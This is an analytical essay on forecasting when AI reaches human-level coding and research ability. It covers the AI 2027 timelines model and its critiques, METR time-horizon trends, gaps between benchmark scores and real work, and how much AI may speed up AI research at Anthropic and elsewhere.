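The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler method extended METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes. The first doubling took 4.5 months, and the forecasters gave roughly a 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

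The faster curve also makes the choice of threshold matter much less. On a plain exponential with the same first doubling, the horizon reaches 1.5 months of work after 45 months and ten years of work after 73 months. On the faster curve, it reaches those lengths after 29 and 37 months. Two forecasters who disagree 80-fold about the horizon a superhuman coder needs would then differ by eight months about the date, instead of 28.

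titotal, who published the critique in June 2025, reports an experiment that shows how little the starting point mattered. A Reddit user changed the initial horizon in the model's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

The "exponential" version of the model wasn't really exponential either, because every curve included an assumed speedup from AI helping with AI research. titotal ran the calculation backwards and found it implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up the work by only 3–30%.

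The forecasters preferred a second, more elaborate method, which started from the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench. The simulation never used their S-curve for that benchmark. They entered the date themselves, though Lifland told titotal that the curve had "informed" their estimates. The method then added time for further growth in the time horizon and for a series of gaps between benchmarks and real engineering. By titotal's count, the horizon step took about 18 months and the remaining steps, which were all direct guesses, took about 24.

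Readers couldn't easily see any of this, because the forecast's best-known chart didn't come from the forecasting model. Its caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, but the forecasting model used 10%. The chart also left out the two earliest AI models. Lifland later agreed the chart was unrepresentative.

titotal also drew six curves, each with a story that could justify it. The dates below are for the 1.5-month and ten-year thresholds.

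| Curve | 1.5 months | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% quicker | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* model, faster-than-exponential version | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve with a ten-hour ceiling | Never | Never |

Events have since ruled out the top two. The 80% horizon passed three hours in April 2026, about six doublings short of 1.5 working months, and nothing suggests that it reached that length by the summer.

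### The reply and the replacement

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes that a bug caused the strange result for 2022. Fixing it moved the median nine months later. The team also addressed every other problem that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and made a few improvements of its own. With the simpler method and Lifland's settings, all these changes together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

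The forecasters say corrections of this size are normal in a young field, and argue that a flawed model combined with intuition is still better than intuition alone. That is probably true for the forecasters, who know which parts of the model are guesses, but less clearly true for readers, who saw a precise date and had no way of knowing that a few corrections could move it by 27 months.

The authors did not back down on the shape of the curve, and now think they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more weight. They argue that objections to infinite horizons often treat the horizon as a measure of a task's inherent difficulty, when it only compares AI with people. I think they are right, but the original write-up contained a good objection to infinite horizons. METR scores an AI by how often it succeeds, not by whether it beats a person, so its 80% horizon stays finite as long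 as it fails more often on longer tasks, as people do too.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thinks much of the dispute is about how closely a model has to match the past, and that titotal sometimes demands too close a match. A model of the future can reasonably miss a few noisy points from 2019. But the bug showed that checking a model against the past is still worthwhile. The forecasters admit that they didn't test how well their faster curve matched earlier horizons before publishing, and that they "got lucky" when the corrected version matched them fairly well.

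The AI Futures Model replaced the earlier model around the start of 2026. It forecasts when an automated coder will arrive and lets visitors to its website enter their own assumptions, so they can see which ones change the forecast and dispute it more easily. In April, when Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, he also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. If the horizon starts at three hours and the doubling time stays constant, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time brings a one-year horizon forward by about 14 months, more than twice the effect of his lower threshold.

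titotal's broader complaint was that METR had only 11 data points, too few to support a model with nine or more adjustable numbers. At least one person at METR seems to prefer something simpler. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers has published a cut-down version of the AI Futures Model.

### The record of simple lines

The best current argument for a slowdown is in *METR time horizons now 10x year*. The paper estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024, and expects the slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027 because of limits on expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A company could expand this training very quickly while it used only a small share of the company's computing power. Once it uses a large share, it can't grow much faster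 than the company's total supply.

A slowdown of this kind would delay long horizons but wouldn't prevent them. If the horizon doubled every 89 days until the end of 2026 and every 196.5 days after that, it would reach a working year in December 2028, 13 months later than if the fast pace had continued. The post still gives a median forecast of three years to AGI.

People who trust the trend can reply that they have heard reasons for a slowdown before. Kannegieter expected a shortage of data, and Kwa and colleagues expected limits on computing power to slow the horizon's growth somewhat. Both reasons were plausible, but the horizon kept doubling. One likely explanation is that AI companies move to a new method as gains from the old one shrink, and several S-curves in a row can look very much like an exponential. A critic can be right that the gains from training on more text are shrinking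 but wrong about total progress, because reinforcement learning is taking over.

Simple trend extrapolations have also been wrong, mostly by predicting slower progress than occurred. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended the long-run trend, and their central estimate for reaching a month-long horizon was mid-2029. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, even the slowest doubling time in METR's table now gives February 2028. Cotra calculated that the same long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026, but METR had already estimated at least 16 hours for a model it tested in March.

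Of titotal's six curves, the one that extended the 2024–25 pace has been the most accurate so far. The 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes in February 2025 to three hours in April 2026. That is one doubling every 3.9 months, close to the roughly 3.8 months that curve assumed. The long-run trend would have given a horizon of about an hour.

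## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

METR's time horizon has kept doubling, but only on tasks that a computer can score. A forecaster who correctly extends the trend to 2028 will know the length of such tasks that an AI can complete that year. Whether the AI can also do someone's job depends on how closely the job resembles those tasks.

### What automatic marking leaves out

Benchmark designers like automatic scoring because it is cheap and holds every model to the same standard, but it requires tasks with a clear goal and an answer that a program can check. Work often doesn't meet those requirements. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that goals can change partway through, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is any good. For example, a manager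 who asks for a plan to keep more customers may not have set a budget. Much of the relevant history may exist only in colleagues' memories, and nobody will know for a year whether the plan worked.

METR has openly listed ways in which its tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin quotes the list in *Against the METR graph*. For example, none of the tasks involves working with or against other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin goes too far, though, in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Programming is knowledge work, and AI agents have also become much better at the real tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them.

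Training makes the problem worse, because developers find it easiest to train models on the kinds of task that benchmarks can score. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. *AI 2027* brought its dates forward because of METR's report on Anthropic, but the same caution applies to that report. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that Anthropic's index measures easily verified tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement.

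In a small study, METR (2025) compared automatic marking with human review. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the maintainers' own tests in 38% of runs, roughly what its one-hour time horizon would suggest. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could have accepted without more work. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests for the new code, and three had poor documentation. Fixing those four would have taken a person about 26 minutes each, a third of the time the original tasks took.

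Both projects have unusually strict standards, and the model is now several generations old. METR also saw the agents make partial progress on documentation and testing, so these skills may be improving as fast as those that can be scored automatically, but from a lower starting point.

Some fields have little evidence either way. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* describes a review of more than 500 studies of AI in medicine. Nearly half of them used exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data. The Index also found that leading models beat human chemists on average on a chemistry test, but scored below 20% at replicating published astrophysics research.

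### Why reliability lags behind

Most employers need an agent that succeeds more than half the time. If a project has five parts and all of them must succeed, an agent with a 50% chance on each part will finish the whole project 3% of the time. At 80% per part, it will finish 33% of the time.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in 2025 for converting between success rates. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of success then falls by half over each fixed length of time, and that half-life, h, is its 50% horizon:

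p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here p(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t. Setting p(t) to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with METR's estimates, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* and, for the two OpenAI models, by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

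| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon rose by only seven minutes. The AIs fail at more short tasks and succeed at more long ones than the half-life model predicts. This suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard for an AI.

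Suppose an agent has a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%. Its overall 50% horizon would be 286 minutes and its 80% horizon 28 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Claude Opus 4.5. Many other mixtures would fit equally well. But if something like this is right, an employer can't assume that the agent will complete any particular 27-minute task 80% of the time, because it might succeed almost always on some and only about half the time on others.

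Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, calls this unevenness "jagged intelligence". In a 2024 post, he wrote that "it’s not always obvious" which tasks a model will do well and which it will fail (quoted in The Indian Express, *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*).

Noise could explain part of the mismatch. If some of METR's "one-hour" tasks take three hours, success will appear to depend less on length than it really does. The estimates also rest on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that determined most of 2025's frontier results. Claude Opus 4.5 may also be an extreme case. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, so the ratio between them is at most 0.25, which is closer to Ord's 0.32 but still below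 it.

### Programmers and freelancers

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

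Checking an agent's work can take so long that even a fairly capable agent slows people down. Suppose a developer gives an agent a task that would take her three hours. The agent completes it 46% of the time, and she does it herself when the agent fails. If checking the result takes 20 minutes, the task takes her just under two hours on average. If checking takes 90 minutes, the average rises to slightly more than three hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

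METR's 2026 follow-up estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted its help, so the trial probably understated the benefit. The 2025 slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current tools, though it is still good evidence that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

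The clearest baseline for paid work outside programming is the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published it in October 2025. The best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on 2.5% of the projects. Later models have improved greatly on other tests, so the figure is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

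OpenAI's newer results on professional tasks come from benchmarks, not from work for paying clients. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports on all five attempts. This is more useful to an employer than the average score because it measures how consistently the model gets the same question right. However, each question has a known answer. In a legal benchmark that OpenAI also used, every assignment comes with a detailed brief, and writing the brief is often a large part of a lawyer's job.

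### METR's tests of judgment

In February, METR said that the best models could do almost all of its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a replacement set in November, with much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. The trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. He adds that METR did not time people on most of the tasks, so most of the human completion times are estimates.

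The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI tests for its own researchers, who found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI models are improving, though. METR rated the newest ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while a year earlier it had rated the best "clearly below the bar". METR's researchers evidently won't use models for this work until they are better than borderline. A handful of such tasks can't establish a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to measure. The sceptical computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

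Tasks can require judgment even when a computer can score the outcome. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, so improvements are easy to measure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, mostly because people spend so long on ideas that fail. METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that even the best model was more cost-effective than people only on budgets up to $3,300.

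### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can see how often agents succeed at work their staff need done. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success varied greatly by type of work. Some of these figures come from OpenAI and the rest from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

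| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The lowest figure is for a kind of programming, so the unevenness isn't just that models are good at code and bad at everything else.

These are real tasks, but OpenAI had to decide which ones succeeded. For the September edition, *Research acceleration* (2026), it used an AI system to classify the outcomes and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed many of the tasks that depend most on judgment. People also stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Researchers delegated longer and more ambitious work as the year went on, which may have lowered the success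 rate. They may also have learned which tasks not to give an agent, which would have raised it.

Drawing METR's type of curve through the two figures for each month turns OpenAI's percentages into rough time horizons. The calculation below assumes the typical task is 2.8 hours long in one group and 5.7 in the other, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
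|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Agents' 50% horizon grew almost as fast on real tasks as on benchmarks, but their 80% horizon barely grew. The 80% figures are much less certain because they describe tasks far shorter than any in the two groups. Changing one of October's percentages by one point can put the 80% horizon anywhere from 12 to 21 minutes.

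### Naam's gap

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, believes the main forecasts badly overstate what AI can do at work. He estimates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on work tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Google's figures, published with Gemini 4 Argon, cover only one period, so they show no trend. For comparison, he estimates the equivalent task lengths, or 80% horizons, on benchmarks, using the Epoch Capabilities Index and a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points. These benchmark horizons are about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times longer than his estimates for real work. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

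Naam's adjustment to OpenAI's figure makes the gap smaller. Some tasks fail because the researcher's request was ambiguous or impossible, or because a tool broke, so he raised the horizon to allow for this. The size of this allowance strongly affects the 80% horizon. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could not score above 80%. On the curve fitted to OpenAI's October figures, removing that many impossible tasks would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44.

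The next table changes one assumption at a time in the comparison with OpenAI.

| Assumption | Size of the gap |
|---|---|
| Naam's estimate | 33 times |
| Use the four hours METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview | 15 times |
| A fifth of the tasks were impossible | 12 times |
| Compare 50% horizons, taking METR's as one working week | 18 times |
| Experts are ten times faster than METR's testers | 3 times |

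The last row matters most. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so they can do the same job much faster. Naam accepts that METR's times might be up to ten times longer than an expert's, and correctly points out that this wouldn't explain the whole gap. A tenfold difference could explain most of it, but ten is the top of the range, so the true correction is probably smaller.

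No reasonable assumption in the table removes the gap, so forecasters shouldn't treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an AI can take over at work. The gap's effect on the date of AGI is less clear. If the gap stays at a factor of 33, real work lags benchmarks by five doublings, or about a year and a half at METR's latest pace. If the gap keeps growing, the delay grows too, and forecasters can't use a benchmark trend to date the automation of real work.

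Naam thinks the gap is growing quickly and, according to Faisal, estimates that it has roughly tripled since June. That estimate relies on the 80% horizon, which is harder to pin down than the 50% horizon. On the 50% figures calculated above, benchmark horizons would have grown about 3.9-fold between March and October and real-work horizons 2.6-fold, so the gap would have widened by about half. Seven months of data from one company, covering a changing mix of tasks, aren't enough to show which pace will last.

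These horizons also measure agents working alone, which is rarely how people use them. A researcher who sees an agent go wrong can correct it after ten minutes, so an agent that can't finish a job alone may still save her most of a day. The horizon on real work is therefore a better guide to when AI could replace her than to when it becomes useful.

### Is something essential missing?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the main thing AI lacks is the ability to learn on the job. New employees are often not much use in their first weeks, and become valuable by remembering corrections and noticing what their colleagues care about. A language model doesn't change after release unless its developer trains it again. It can read notes from earlier sessions, but Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written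 instructions.

His argument may explain part of Naam's gap. METR compares AI with skilled newcomers, while OpenAI compares it with people who have been in the job for months or years. If the experienced people are several times faster than the newcomers, much of that difference comes from what they have learned on the job. A model could therefore match every newcomer on METR's tasks and still be far behind an experienced employee.

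Karpathy also listed continual learning among the missing abilities when he said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Two months later, according to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, new coding agents impressed Karpathy so much that he compared their effect on programming to a magnitude 9 earthquake. The two views are consistent, since a tool can transform programming without learning from experience. But his surprise shows how quickly an expert's sense of what agents can't do may go out of date.

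Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has the more basic objection that a system trained mainly on text can't learn how the physical world behaves well enough to plan in it. He thinks human-level intelligence will require a different design that learns from video and other sensory data. Most researchers surveyed in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence also doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI.

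Even if all these critics are right, AI laboratories can look for new methods, as they already did once during the current boom when they turned to reinforcement learning. They currently have little reason to commit fully to an untested design because the existing one keeps improving. If it stopped improving, they could assign thousands of researchers to the search, with far more computing power than any earlier generation had.

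Companies might also find a partial substitute for continual learning. They now release new models every few months, so they can train each one on the last one's mistakes. That would help with mistakes that many users encounter, but less with knowledge that one employer wants to keep private. A model that learned continually but needed 100 times as many corrections as a person wouldn't solve the problem either, because training it would take people too long.

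If AGI needs a new idea, that is a reason for a later and wider forecast. How much later depends on how quickly someone finds the idea. If the chance of finding it is 20% a year, the chance of finding it within five years is 67%. At 3% a year, the five-year chance is 14%. Benchmark results don't show which rate is closer to the truth, and the researchers who planned the Dartmouth project also thought that talent and time would be enough.

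The answer also depends on the milestone. An AI company might automate most of its coding with models that never learn on the job, if people keep good notes and retrain the models often. If the milestone is AI that can do every office job, AI would have to match employees who are valuable because they know one organisation well. A test of this would put an AI agent and a new employee in the same job for six months and compare how much each improves.

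## How much can AI speed up AI research?

Automating AI research would change the date of AGI more than automating any other job. If AI takes over this work, trends such as METR's could steepen, and forecasts that extend them at a steady rate would then put AGI too late. Many forecasts of superintelligence within a few years rest on this idea, as did I. J. Good's guess that science would explode in 1978. The size of the effect depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much of the research AI can't speed up.

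### The feedback condition

Suppose AI can do everything a human AI researcher does, and a company runs as many of these AI researchers as its chips allow. They find a better way to train or run the model, and its efficiency doubles. The same chips now support twice as many researchers, which should bring the next improvement sooner. But the researchers probably found the easiest improvements first, so the next doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last.

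The outcome depends on a number called r, the returns to research: how many times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. The next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and the company can now do that work twice as fast. It therefore takes this many times as long:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before, because the gain in research ability outweighs the rising difficulty of new ideas. If r is below 1, the rising difficulty outweighs the gain, and progress slows. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that the number of chips stays constant.

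| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Five doublings (32-fold) | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 15.5 years | Never |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 5 years | Never |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2 years | 4.6 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |

The last column can't be literally true, because efficiency must have some physical limit and r would fall as researchers approached it. The arithmetic is the same as for the time-horizon curves on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. But researchers can try to measure r, whereas the 10% was a guess.

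Estimates of r so far fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, for which they had unusually good data. Most of their estimates for fields of AI were above 1 but very imprecise. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, estimated that r would be about 1.2 when AI takes over the research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r is 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and if r is 3.6, it takes about 40% less time.

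AI can speed up research a great deal even when r is below 1, but the speedup fades. Suppose r is 0.5 and automation multiplies research effort by ten overnight. A doubling of efficiency that would have taken people a year takes 1.2 months. The next three doublings take 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 months, so efficiency rises 16-fold in a year and a half. The fifth takes 19 months, longer than the year people needed for a doubling at the start. A sudden acceleration could therefore be the start of a runaway process or a large but temporary speedup, and the two might look alike for the first year or so.

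### Amdahl's law

The feedback argument starts from AI that does all of the research, but today's AI does only part of it. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If AI makes a fraction f of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

In a hypothetical 100-day research project, a researcher spends 80 days writing code and analysing results and 20 days waiting for models to train. If AI does the 80 days' work ten times faster, that work takes eight days and the whole project takes 28, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that work instantly, the researcher would still wait 20 days, so the project could never run more than five times faster.

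Extending AI to more of the work can therefore matter more than making it faster at what it already does. If AI made 90% of the project ten times faster, the whole project would go 5.3 times faster, compared with 5 times if AI did 80% of it instantly. This is a reason to pay attention to the tasks agents do worst. Inside OpenAI, for example, agents successfully complete most of the monitoring of training runs but only a quarter of the coding for systems that run finished models.

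Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, which they usually don't. When code takes little effort to write, a researcher can build better measurements into each experiment and learn more from the same 20 days of waiting. She may also have far more code to check, which would lengthen the part of the job that AI hasn't sped up.

### Can more researchers make up for scarce chips?

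The most serious bottleneck may be computing power for experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research computing budget on experiments and unreleased models, and much less on the final training of the models it released. If AI supplied a million extra researchers, they would have to share the same chips, and most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a similar argument for Epoch AI in 2025, that automating research alone would achieve less than many people expect. Estimates of r may also be too high, because computing power was growing fast while software improved, and some of the gains attributed to researchers' effort may have come from having more chips.

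Davidson thinks that a shortage of chips would slow the feedback much less than this, at least at first. More efficient algorithms let a company train a model of a given ability with less computation, so the same chips can run more experiments. Better researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and learn more from small models. Sceptics can reply that a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. If researchers have to test their ideas on models near the frontier, each experiment gets bigger as the models do, and better algorithms don't make many more experiments possible.

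Economists can express the disagreement in one formula:

Y = (a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research, L is the amount of research labour and K is the computing power for experiments, all relative to today. The weight a reflects how much labour matters, and ρ (rho) sets how easily labour can replace computing power. When ρ is −1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with a as the share of the work that AI speeds up. The table shows the pace of research when labour grows, computing power stays fixed and a is one half.

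| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

With ten times the labour, the most pessimistic and most optimistic rows differ by less than a factor of two, which would be hard to detect in a real company. With unlimited labour, the speedup is capped at 2 in one row and has no limit in another. Evidence from the early stages of automation is therefore a poor guide to whether chips will hold back the later ones.

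Historical data don't settle how easily labour can replace computing power either. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025, using a decade of data from four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, labour could easily replace computing power, but in another, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, it hardly could at all. A laboratory could learn more by giving similar teams very different numbers of chips and comparing what they discover.

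### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence of how much AI already speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led the *AI 2027* group to bring its dates forward. METR's staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents, though Anthropic turned down a few requests. They didn't try the unreleased models, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that they hadn't asked to.

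The public version of the report centres on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The estimate depends a good deal on which models are included and which method is used.

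| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's document on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, adding newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

The scores of Anthropic's newer, unreleased models make it much harder to believe that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October, The Indian Express reports. Mowshowitz points out that someone could argue for the single jump based on public models alone.

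METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. If 80% is right, AI alone has multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7. Most of this speedup came from people using AI as an assistant. METR understood that AI could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might.

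METR also looked for anything that would stop the acceleration within 12 months, such as a shortage of data, ideas or computing power for experiments, and found no convincing evidence of any. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, so it has little confidence in this finding. Epoch AI's sceptics argue about what happens when research labour multiplies but the number of chips does not. Anthropic's supply of chips was growing throughout, so the finding is also weak evidence against them.

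The 1.9 figure doesn't show that r is above 1 either. It is an estimate of how much faster progress is now, while r determines whether such a gain leads to further gains. Estimating r would require comparing improvements in Anthropic's software with the effort that went into them, but Anthropic kept METR's estimates of algorithmic progress out of the public report.

### What the public can't check

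METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key measurements and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Head Topics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*, METR described most of the missing information as "very high-level". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk giving other companies a roadmap. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

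METR has some claim to be trusted here. Anthropic gave it free use of its models but no payment, and METR kept control of its conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. But METR depends on companies for access, and admits that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it may have had an interest in investors hearing that its research had doubled in speed.

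Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider who relied on the August statement would have been close to the right number but underestimated how unsure Anthropic was about it.

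### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the index implies. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half as much. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them quickly and because speeding up individual employees doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount.

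Amdahl's law shows how both numbers could be right. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and doesn't speed up the other half, research overall goes 1.85 times faster, close to METR's 1.9. The next table gives the share of the work that AI would have to speed up twelvefold to produce each of METR's estimates.

| Measured speed-up | Share of work, if AI caused all of it | Share of work, if AI caused 80% of it |
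|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 31% | 26% |
| 1.9 | 52% | 46% |
| 2.8 | 70% | 64% |

This doesn't confirm the employees' figure, because almost any figure would fit. To produce a speed-up of 1.9, AI would need to affect 48% of the work if they had reported a hundredfold gain, and 63% if they had reported a fourfold gain. All of these shares are believable. The required share would be smaller if people could use the extra output to make up for the work that remains slow. If ρ were zero instead of −1, about a quarter of the work would be enough.

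Amdahl's law also explains why the next improvement in a model may speed up research less than employees expect. If AI helps with half the work, making that half 12 times as productive instead of six raises the overall speed-up from 1.71 times to 1.85 times, a gain of only 8%. If the next model instead made nine-tenths of the work 12 times as productive, the overall speed-up would rise to 5.7 times.

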